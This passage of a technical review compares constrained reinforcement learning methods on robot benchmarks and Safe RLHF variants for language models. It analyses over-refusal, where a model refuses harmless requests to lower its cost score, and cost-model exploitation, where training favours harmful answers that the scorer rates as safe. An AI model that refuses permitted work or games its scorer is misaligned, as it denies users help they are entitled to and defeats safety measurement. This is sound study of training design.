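For training, Belouadah and colleagues report *violation frequency* (the share of epochs in which the cost is over the limit), *time to safety* (the number of epochs until the cost is back within the limit) and *reward preservation* (the reward after the recovery divided by the reward before it). If the cost goes over the limit in epoch 200 and falls back within it in epoch 206, while the reward falls from 20 to 19, the time to safety is 6 and the reward preservation is 0.95.

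The next table averages their results over the nine tasks for the six methods with complete figures. APPO combines a multiplier with a quadratic penalty. CUP, like FOCOPS, updates in two stages.

| Method | Time to safety, in epochs | Violations per run | Reward preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPO | 4.3 | 117 | 1.00 |
| CSPO | 4.5 | 78 | 0.99 |
| PID | 8.5 | 126 | 0.97 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12.3 | 115 | 0.94 |
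| CUP | 18.0 | 104 | 1.00 |
| FOCOPS | 26.8 | 140 | 0.99 |

The violations are presumably single epochs, because 115 separate violations of 12.3 epochs each wouldn't fit into a run of 500.

APPO, CSPO and PID all react more strongly to a current violation than an ordinary multiplier does, and all three recovered faster. CSPO recovered fastest on six tasks and APPO on the other three, which all had speed limits. CSPO also had the fewest violations on five tasks. The methods differed little in reward preservation, which was close to 1 in most cases.

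PID recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on seven of the nine tasks but had more violations on seven. These results are compatible because a method that holds the cost close to the limit of 25 will cross it often but briefly, while one whose cost swings widely will cross it less often but stay over for longer.

Some of the crossings may also be noise. Each epoch on the navigation tasks contains 20 episodes. Suppose a policy has an expected cost of 22 and its episode costs have a standard deviation of 20. The average of 20 episodes then has a standard error of 4.5, so about a quarter of the policy's epochs would count as violations even though it meets the limit of 25. If its expected cost were exactly 25, about half would.

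None of the three measures records how far the cost exceeds the limit. Ten epochs at a cost of 26 count the same as ten epochs at 200, although the agent does far more harm at 200.

### Safe at the end, unsafe on the way

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that runs entirely on graphics processors, which made much longer training practical. They tested seven constrained methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten runs of 500 million steps in each of the 24 settings. The tasks include navigation, running below a speed limit, walking under a low ceiling and walking with some feet off the ground. The main results cover only the final policies, averaged over 128 test episodes. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost is below 25.

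| Method | Settings within the limit | Highest final cost | Settings with the best safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 25.3 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 32.5 | 6 |
| PID | 19 | 26.5 | 1 |
| P3O | 17 | 29.0 | 8 |
| CRPO | 14 | 36.3 | 3 |
| Fixed penalty | 12 | 418 | 1 |
| Sauté | 6 | 481 | 1 |

Sauté adds the remaining cost budget to the robot's observations. Unconstrained PPO had the best safe reward in the other two settings.

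PPO-Lagrangian was the most reliable method but rarely had the best safe reward. P3O, which penalizes only the excess over the limit, had the best safe reward most often. Counting failures exaggerates some of the differences between methods. For example, PID failed in five settings but never exceeded the cost limit by more than 1.5.

An appendix reports violations during training for four of the methods at the easiest level. The measure is the average excess over the limit across the whole run, divided by the limit. The late learner and the oscillator, two of the invented six-episode runs, would both score 0.5, because each exceeds the limit by an average of 12.5 per episode, which is half the limit.

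On this measure, P3O was the worst of the four on every task except running in a circle. When the humanoid had to stay below a speed limit, P3O's average excess was more than 25, although its final policy had a cost of only 19.3. PPO-Lagrangian and PID also exceeded the cost limit on that task during training and met it at the end. FOCOPS never exceeded it, but its reward was 228, compared with 2443 for PPO-Lagrangian, so its humanoid had barely learned to walk.

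During training, PID control exceeded the cost limit by less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method exceeded it. Their final costs and rewards were often similar, so a table of final policies would not show the main benefit of PID control. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes that many benchmarks report only the reward and cost of the final policy.

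### Does the kind of caution predict violations?

The table sorts the methods by how they treat cost. Counts out of 9 come from Belouadah and colleagues' tasks, counts out of 20 from Ji and colleagues' navigation tasks, and counts out of 24 from Tomilin and colleagues' settings.

| Special treatment of cost | Method | Final policy within the limit | During training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiplier only | PPO-Lagrangian | 5 of 9, 14 of 20, 23 of 24 | Wide swings, slow recovery |
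| Faster multiplier | PID | 5 of 9, 9 of 20, 19 of 24 | Smaller excess, faster recovery, more frequent crossings |
| Extra correction over the limit | CSPO | 9 of 9 | Fast recovery, fewest violations |
| Penalty on the excess | P3O | 17 of 24 | Largest excess of four methods |
| Barrier below the limit | IPO | 1 of 9 | Not measured |
| Barrier below the limit, cost first above it | C-TRPO | 6 of 9 | Less excess than CPO on six of eight tasks in its own paper |
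| Cost alone when one update can't reach the limit | CPO | 8 of 20 | Higher cost rate than PPO-Lagrangian in 2019 |
| Cost first when over the limit | CRPO | 14 of 24 | Not measured |

The clearest pattern is that reacting faster makes violations shorter or smaller. Three benchmarks with different software show this. PID exceeded the limit by less than PPO-Lagrangian in Tomilin and colleagues' tests, recovered faster in Belouadah and colleagues', and spent less time far above the limit in Ji and colleagues'. But in none of the three did PID's final policies meet the limit more often than PPO-Lagrangian's.

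IPO and C-TRPO both use barriers that make them more conservative before cost reaches the limit, but their results were very different. Giving cost priority did not ensure safety either. CRPO stops optimizing reward whenever it detects a violation, and CPO does so when no single update can bring the cost back to the limit. Either rule helps only if the method detects the violation in time and can predict which update will lower the cost. The type of task was at least as good a predictor of violations as the method's rules. C-TRPO used the same rules throughout, but it met the limit on every speed task and only one navigation task.

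The main comparisons do not test two of the more cautious approaches, which are deliberately raising cost estimates and requiring safety in several simulators. Tomilin and colleagues did test stricter limits, training PPO-Lagrangian at 15, 25 and 35. The method adapted to each limit, but the reward lost by tightening the limit from 25 to 15 was much larger than the reward gained by loosening it to 35.

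### What else differs between the methods

A method's results depend on settings unrelated to its kind of caution. Belouadah and colleagues used a penalty factor of 20 for P3O on every task. In Tomilin and colleagues' version, the factor starts at 0.01 and rises by 10 percent each time P3O detects a violation, so it takes 80 increases to reach 20. This low starting factor may explain much of P3O's excess during training, in which case the result would be weak evidence about penalties on the excess in general.

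Tuning can also change how the methods rank. Belouadah and colleagues chose different correction strengths for CSPO on speed and navigation tasks, but kept a single factor throughout for the penalty methods. Tomilin and colleagues found that narrowing PPO's clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward for pushing a box from 25 to 81. FOCOPS scored 50, so the change reversed their order. The final cost hardly changed, from 24.6 to 24.9. Smaller steps therefore helped the robot learn the task but didn't make its final policy safer, though the results don't include violations during training.

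The same method can also meet the cost limit in one library and exceed it in another. Ji and colleagues compared their code with older implementations on identical tasks. On the point robot's goal task, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 37.5 in their library and about 19 in OpenAI's original code. On the car's button task, FOCOPS had a cost of 30 in their library and 150 in its authors' code. These gaps are larger than most of the differences between methods. Software also affects violations during training. On a matched task with the ant robot, Tomilin and colleagues' PPO-Lagrangian overshot the limit less than OmniSafe's did.

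Belouadah and colleagues compared their own implementation of CSPO with baselines from OmniSafe. They argue that the comparison with PPO-Lagrangian isolates the benefit of their correction, because CSPO becomes PPO-Lagrangian when the correction's strength is zero. But CSPO clips reward with a minimum and cost with a maximum, whereas OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian clips the combined advantage once. This difference would remain with the correction switched off, so the comparison tests two sources of caution together, the correction and the separate clipping.

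Small differences between methods are unreliable when each method is trained only a few times. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method 20 times on the easiest tasks to see how quickly the results settle. With three runs, as in the 2019 benchmark, the 95 percent interval extended about 40 percent of the mean to each side. With five, as in Belouadah and colleagues' tests, it extended 22 percent. The 2019 benchmark is more reliable than this suggests because it averages over 18 tasks. On two of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks, the first three runs happened to agree and gave a narrower interval than all 20, so a narrow interval from a few runs can be misleading.

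### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A better test would start from one implementation of PPO-Lagrangian and compare versions that each add one kind of caution. One version would change only how the objective clips cost. Another would raise the cost estimate where several critics disagree, a third would make the multiplier respond faster, and a fourth would add a barrier below the cost limit. Everything else would stay the same, including the networks, the amount of data and the number of settings tried in tuning.

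Each version would also need a control with a stricter limit. For example, if raising the cost estimates leads to a final cost of 20 under a limit of 25, the control should be plain PPO-Lagrangian with its limit lowered until its final cost is also 20. If both exceed the original limit of 25 by the same total amount during training, raising the estimates has only had the effect of a stricter limit. If raising the estimates leads to less excess at the same final cost and reward, the improvement depends on where the method is cautious.

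A further control would apply the same caution to reward, subtracting from the reward estimates the same multiple of the critics' disagreement that is added to the cost estimates. If this version were as safe as one that is cautious about cost alone, the benefit would come from caution in general rather than from treating cost more conservatively than reward.

The experiment should count every training episode and report the total excess over 25, the worst episodes and the reward earned. It should include both speed and navigation tasks, and tune each version on different tasks from those used for the final comparison. Testing ten versions on eight tasks, with 20 runs of each version on each task, would require 1600 runs. Tomilin and colleagues ran plain PPO for 500 million steps on their reaching task in 13 minutes. At that speed, the experiment would take about two weeks on a single graphics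 processor, but humanoid simulations are slower and would make it somewhat longer.

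## Do the same choices matter for helpful and harmless language models?

A designer who trains a language model to be helpful while limiting how harmful its answers are faces the same choices as with the robot, but caution about cost has to guard against different failures. Text written during training rarely hurts anyone, the cost is a learned estimate, and a model can meet a limit on average while some of its answers are plainly dangerous. The most important choices are therefore which answers the constraint counts and how it counts them.

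### A model for help and a model for harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) treats the language model as the policy. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a short piece of text. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer $y$ a score $R(y)$ and predicts that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(R(y_1)-R(y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training then pushes the language model toward answers with high scores.

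A single preference ranking combines helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. If someone asks how to break into a neighbor's house, clear instructions are more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. For Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues had people rank each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The labelers also marked each answer as safe or harmful, using a list of 14 kinds of harm. They agreed with one another on 69 percent of the helpfulness rankings and 67 percent of the safety rankings, compared with 62 percent when they gave one overall preference.

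The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. A separate cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and from the labels. For a pair in which $y_1$ is the more harmful answer, its loss is

$$-\ln\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big)-\ln\sigma\big(s_1C(y_1)\big)-\ln\sigma\big(s_2C(y_2)\big),$$

where $s$ is +1 for an answer labeled harmful and −1 for one labeled safe. The label terms make zero the boundary between safe and harmful. On their own, they would also make $\sigma(C)$ the estimated probability that a labeler calls the answer harmful, which is 12 percent at a score of −2 and over 99.99 percent at +10.

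Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to score zero or less. They considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average score instead and adjusted a multiplier by

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,(J_C-d).$$

This rule keeps $\lambda$ positive without a floor at zero, but it brings back the delay that the floor prevents. Each update changes $1/\lambda$ by about $\alpha$ times the distance from the limit. With $\alpha=0.04$, a hundred updates at 3 below the limit reduce $\lambda$ from 1 to about 0.08. If the average score then rises to 3 above the limit, $\lambda$ takes about another hundred updates to return to 1.

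Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. In each round they collected answers, labeled them, trained new reward and cost models, and updated the policy. The limit on the average cost score was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Human labelers judged 53 percent of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.5 percent of the final model's. The labelers also found the final model considerably more helpful. From the second round on, the researchers added prompts written to provoke harmful answers, so the improvement reflects better data as well as the multiplier.

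Dai and colleagues tested the moving multiplier more directly by comparing it with seven fixed weights on safety cost, from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 to judge the answers. Weights of 5 and above sacrificed helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 and below sacrificed harmlessness. Weights of 1 and 2 improved the model less than the moving multiplier did. The researchers tested no weight between 2 and 5, so one in that range might have done better.

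### What changes when the cost is a score

Safety Gym's software counts unsafe contacts exactly, but a language model's cost score can be wrong, and training can exploit the errors. Picking answers with low scores favors those whose cost is underestimated, as also happens with a robot's cost critic. The first cost model in Safe RLHF correctly classified 96 percent of test answers as safe or harmful, but the models from the next two rounds were right only about 85 percent of the time. Raising the multiplier strengthens the incentive to produce harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe, without correcting the model's errors. A penalty for drifting from the starting model limits how far training can change it to produce such answers.

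Harm during training also matters less for a language model than for a robot on a factory floor, because a dangerous answer usually reaches only a log file and perhaps the people who label it. It is therefore often enough for the model to be safe by the end of training. Safety during training matters more once the model controls equipment. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains models that steer a robot arm from camera images and instructions, where one bad contact can break hardware. The method runs its trial and error inside a learned video model that predicts the result of each movement, so the unsafe attempts happen only in simulation.

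The third change is in how much a safe result can offset unsafe ones when costs are averaged. A robot's cost can't fall below zero, so under a limit of 25 a perfectly safe episode can offset at most 25 units of excess elsewhere. A language model's cost score has no lower bound, so lowering an answer's score from −10 to −30 offsets two more answers at +10, even though it removes practically no risk.

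Suppose a model answers ten prompts, and nine answers score −2 while one scores +10. The average is

$$\frac{9\cdot(-2)+10}{10}=-0.8.$$

This meets a limit of zero, although one answer is clearly harmful. A moving multiplier would fall, which weakens the pressure to fix that answer. A stricter limit doesn't necessarily help. If the nine safe answers drop to −5 and the harmful one stays at +10, the average is −3.5, which meets the limit of −3 from the later rounds of Safe RLHF.

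### Charging each answer for its own harm

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". Their method, RePO, sets every negative cost score to zero before averaging:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\big[R-\lambda\max(0,C)\big]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The last term penalizes drift from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the example, the average of $C$ is −0.8, but the average of $\max(0,C)$ is 1, and only changing the harmful answer can lower it. RePO raises $\lambda$ by a multiple of this second average after each batch and never lowers $\lambda$.

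RePO applies the rule by splitting each batch in two. Safe answers contribute only their reward objective $L_R$, while harmful ones contribute $(L_R-\lambda L_C)/(1+\lambda)$. At $\lambda=1$, the nine safe answers train the model only for helpfulness, and the harmful tenth gives help and harm equal weight. The paper's printed formulas for reward and cost both use clipping with a minimum, as *Safe RLHF*'s do.

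Peng and colleagues prove that their problem is equivalent to requiring every possible answer to be safe, provided $\lambda$ can grow without limit. A language model gives almost any text some small probability, so it can hardly meet that requirement exactly, and $\lambda$ would keep growing. In practice they cap $\lambda$, so a high enough reward can still outweigh the penalty for an unsafe answer. The method therefore discourages individual violations but doesn't rule them out.

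The table compares the methods on two small models. The cost model that RePO used in training also scored the answers for the first two results columns. GPT-4 judged answers to a partly different set of prompts.

| Model and method | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.2 | 44% | 24% | |
| Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 91% | 51% | −0.71 |
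| RePO | −13.9 | 96% | 72% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before | 7.5 | 42% | 22% | |
| Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 77% | 46% | −1.20 |
| RePO | −12.4 | 91% | 69% | +0.16 |

With Llama, Safe RLHF's average cost was far below zero, yet the same cost model rated almost a quarter of its answers unsafe, so safe answers do offset unsafe ones in the average in practice. RePO's average cost was also much lower than Safe RLHF's, and a stricter limit for Safe RLHF might have closed part of the gap. The Alpaca results are better evidence because the two methods had similar average costs and RePO still gave fewer than half as many unsafe answers. However, Peng and colleagues used the publicly released Safe RLHF version of Alpaca instead of training it under matched conditions.

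### Being confident about an average

A different worry is that the average itself may be wrong, because it comes from a limited sample of answers. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, handle this with a method called HC-RLHF. During training, it requires

$$\hat\mu_C+K\,\hat\sigma_C\le d,$$

where $\hat\mu_C$ and $\hat\sigma_C$ are the mean and standard deviation of the cost scores. Afterwards it tests the finished model on $m$ prompts that it had set aside. The model passes if

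$$\hat\mu_C+t\,\frac{\hat\sigma_C}{\sqrt m}\le d,$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the chosen confidence. If the model fails, the method returns no model at all, and the designer can keep the old one.

At 90 percent confidence, the ten answers from the example give an upper bound of $-0.8+1.38\cdot1.2\approx0.86$, so the model fails the test. With 100 answers in the same proportions, ten of them harmful, the bound is −0.33 and the model passes. The test guards against mistaking a bad average for a good one, but a model with a good average can pass even if some of its answers are harmful.

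The training constraint is stricter, because $K$ depends partly on the batch size and doesn't shrink to zero as data accumulates. The paper's formula gives a $K$ of about 0.69 for a batch of 64 and a test set of 4000. The example's value is then $-0.8+0.69\cdot3.6\approx1.7$, which violates the constraint. So this method does discourage spread, but 0.69 is far below the 4.36 that Cantelli's inequality requires to keep the chance of a harmful answer below 5 percent.

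With the limit set to zero and a permitted failure rate of 10 percent, HC-RLHF returned no unsafe model in 30 trials. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Every candidate passed the final test, so the trials don't show whether the test would catch an unsafe model. In single runs with Llama at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. In GPT-4's comparisons of their answers to 100 test prompts, HC-RLHF won 55 to 30 on helpfulness and 46 to 29 on harmlessness, with the rest tied.

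The guarantee covers the cost model's score, not actual harm, and it assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that people may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection. A confidence bound can't account for prompts that the sample doesn't represent.

### Constraining the whole distribution

The successor to HC-RLHF compares all the costs of the new model with all those of the starting model. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, sort both sets of scores and compare them rank by rank. If $Q(q)$ is the score that a share $q$ of answers stays below, their method, RAD, requires

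$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\ Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)\,dq\ \ge\ \kappa.$$

The weights $w$ let a designer emphasize the most harmful answers.

With equal weights, this constraint adds up the cost reductions at the ranks where the new model is safer and ignores the ranks where it is more harmful. Suppose the starting model has nine answers with cost 0 and one with cost 5, and the new model has nine with cost −12 and one with cost 10. The integral is $0.9\cdot12=10.8$, which satisfies the paper's requirement of $\kappa=10$ even though the worst answer's cost has risen from 5 to 10. Any model whose average cost is at least 10 lower than the starting model's passes, so the unweighted constraint is never stricter than the corresponding limit on the average. If all the weight falls on the worst tenth of answers, the integral is zero and the new model fails.

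The experiments with Qwen2.5-3B fit this analysis fairly well. The table shows the share of answers that the cost model rated safe, averaged over three runs. It also shows the results of comparisons with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harm, in which another language model chose the less harmful answer. The cost model rated 93 percent of Safe RLHF's answers safe.

| Weighting of costs | Safe answers | HarmBench wins | HarmBench losses |
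|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| One high quantile | 88% | 40% | 32% |
| Worst answers only (CVaR) | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| Linear | 94% | 34% | 29% |
| Wang | 96% | 25% | 26% |
| Power | 96% | 30% | 21% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28% | 20% |

Two of the seven RAD models gave a lower share of safe answers than Safe RLHF, although the paper states that RAD models are safer throughout. One of the two, the version with equal weights, also lost slightly more often than it won on HarmBench. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a less harmful tail and more safe answers, so ranking the two by average cost would have wrongly put Safe RLHF ahead. The CVaR version was also less helpful than Safe RLHF, according to the reward model. The power, exponential and Wang versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF, so putting extra weight on the tail doesn't always reduce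 helpfulness.

### A fixed penalty and a bounded score

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) replaces the moving multiplier with P3O's fixed penalty on excess cost, $\lambda\max(0,\ J_C-d)$. The maximum applies to the average cost rather than to each answer, so safe answers can still offset unsafe ones, which RePO prevents. Pandit and colleagues chose this because they expect a constraint on the worst answer to make training brittle.

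Pandit and colleagues prove that if rewards are between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and the weight $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the average cost exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. If rewards range from $-R_{\max}$ to $R_{\max}$, the weight has to be twice as large, because breaking the limit can then gain up to $2R_{\max}$. With rewards between 0 and 10, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.01 takes a weight of 1000. At a weight of 10, the theorem allows an excess of 1, which is the entire range of this method's cost score. In practice they use a moderate weight, so "certifiable" describes the theorem more than the trained model.

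Their change to the cost score may matter more. Their cost model is a classifier that outputs a score between 0 (safe) and 1 (harmful). On that scale, nine of the ten answers from the example would score about 0.12 and the other would score 1, for an average of 0.21. That average exceeds a limit of 0.05, and it would still do so if the nine safe answers scored zero. An average of at most 0.05 means that no more than 10 percent of answers can score 0.5 or higher. A bounded score therefore removes most of the compensation, even though the constraint is still an average.

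Pandit and colleagues also object to learning cost from rankings. If both answers in a pair are safe, the ranking still pushes one score up, possibly past zero. Five answers to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels, so the rankings can outweigh the labels. However, Dai and colleagues had found that training reduced harm much less when they used a plain classifier's output as the cost than when they used their combined model. A ranking identifies the worse of two harmful answers, while a classifier that is certain about both gives almost no direction for training. Neither comparison settles which kind of score is better, since the two groups used different data and penalties.

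### Why reward and cost need separate scales

Many language models now train without a critic. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. With a cost constraint, the designer can combine reward and cost before standardizing, or standardize each one and then combine them. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the order affects how training responds to the multiplier.

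Combining first gives

$$A=\frac{S-\bar S}{\sigma_S},\qquad S=\lambda_R R-\lambda C,$$

with $\lambda_R=1-\lambda$. Suppose that within a group, reward has a standard deviation of 1, cost has one of 5, and the two are uncorrelated. In units of standard deviations, the actual weights on reward and cost are then $\lambda_R/\sigma_S$ and $5\lambda/\sigma_S$.

| Multiplier $\lambda$ | Reward weight, combined first | Cost weight, combined first | Reward weight, separate | Cost weight, separate |
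|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When reward and cost are combined before standardization, raising the multiplier from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the weight on reward by more than two thirds but increases the weight on cost by only a quarter, because the divisor grows too. If the constraint is still unmet, further increases in the multiplier can hardly strengthen the cost term. When reward and cost are standardized separately, the multiplier sets their weights directly.

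Girgis and colleagues found that combining scores before standardizing them can produce too much caution or too little. In a small grid with lava tiles, it drove violations to almost zero, although the permitted rate of unsafe episodes was 1 percent. In a driving simulation, it produced too little caution. The car stayed on the drivable area in 88.7 percent of ordinary scenes, compared with 92.8 percent under separate standardization and a target of 99 percent. On school mathematics problems, where correctness was one of the constraints, a model with 7 billion parameters got 73 percent right with combined scores and 89 percent with separate ones. None of these tasks measures harmful answers.

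As with FSRL's rescaling, separate standardization can magnify small differences in cost. If nine answers to a prompt have a cost of −2 and a harmful tenth has a cost of +10, the harmful answer lies 3 standard deviations above the group's average. If nine answers to another prompt have a cost of −2 and the tenth has a cost of −1.9, the tenth also lies 3 standard deviations above its group's average and gets the same penalty. Girgis and colleagues avoid this by using costs of 0 or 1, so a group without violations has no cost signal. With a continuous score, a designer could set negative values to zero first, as RePO does, and then standardize. *SafeDojo* separately standardizes predicted collision risks, which are continuous, so small differences between safe movements may receive too much weight.

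### The price of refusing too much

A language model can lower its cost score by refusing harmless requests. Suppose every answer in the example has a reward of 5. A refusal to any request has a reward of 1 and a cost of −12. Refusing the one harmful request lowers the average cost from −0.8 to −3. To meet any limit below −3, the model must also refuse some of the nine harmless requests, although its answers to them were already safe.

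The multiplier has the same effect. The harmful answer scores higher than a refusal while $5-10\lambda>1+12\lambda$, so the model refuses once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.18. For a harmless request, an answer scores $5+2\lambda$ and a refusal scores $1+12\lambda$, so the model refuses once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.4. If negative costs count as zero, the model refuses the harmful request above 0.4 and never refuses the harmless one. Counting only violations therefore allows a much stronger penalty without causing refusals of harmless requests, provided the cost model correctly separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

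*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of comparison without retraining the language model. The method samples several answers and returns the one with the highest $R-\lambda C$. Since the average cost can only fall as $\lambda$ rises, a simple search on a small set of prompts finds the $\lambda$ that meets the limit. This avoids oscillation during training, but the method still uses unbounded costs and the same $\lambda$ for every prompt, so a strict limit can cause the same needless refusals.

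The results for RePO fit the argument about refusals. Safe RLHF made both models less helpful, while RePO made them slightly more helpful and safer. But a helpfulness score is only an indirect measure of over-refusal, because it also reflects how clear and complete the answers are.

Errors in the cost model cause excess caution more directly. Pandit and colleagues give examples in which Safe RLHF's cost model rated replies as unsafe because of alarming words. One reply told a novelist that a character can't realistically open a lock without a tool. Another refused to help with a deception, calling it dangerous and unethical. The researchers' own classifier scored both as safe. But they label any information that could help a criminal as unsafe, regardless of why the user wants it, which could lead a model to refuse legitimate questions.

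Finer labels may reduce such false alarms. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which extends the approach to images, graded harm as minor, moderate or severe. It also rated a refusal that explains the danger as safer than a bare one. A filter trained only on "safe" and "unsafe" labels caught 93 percent of harmful exchanges but also flagged 47 percent of harmless ones. A filter trained on the grades caught 87 percent and flagged 20 percent. Whether the missed cases are acceptable depends on their severity, which a cost based only on the "unsafe" label can't express.
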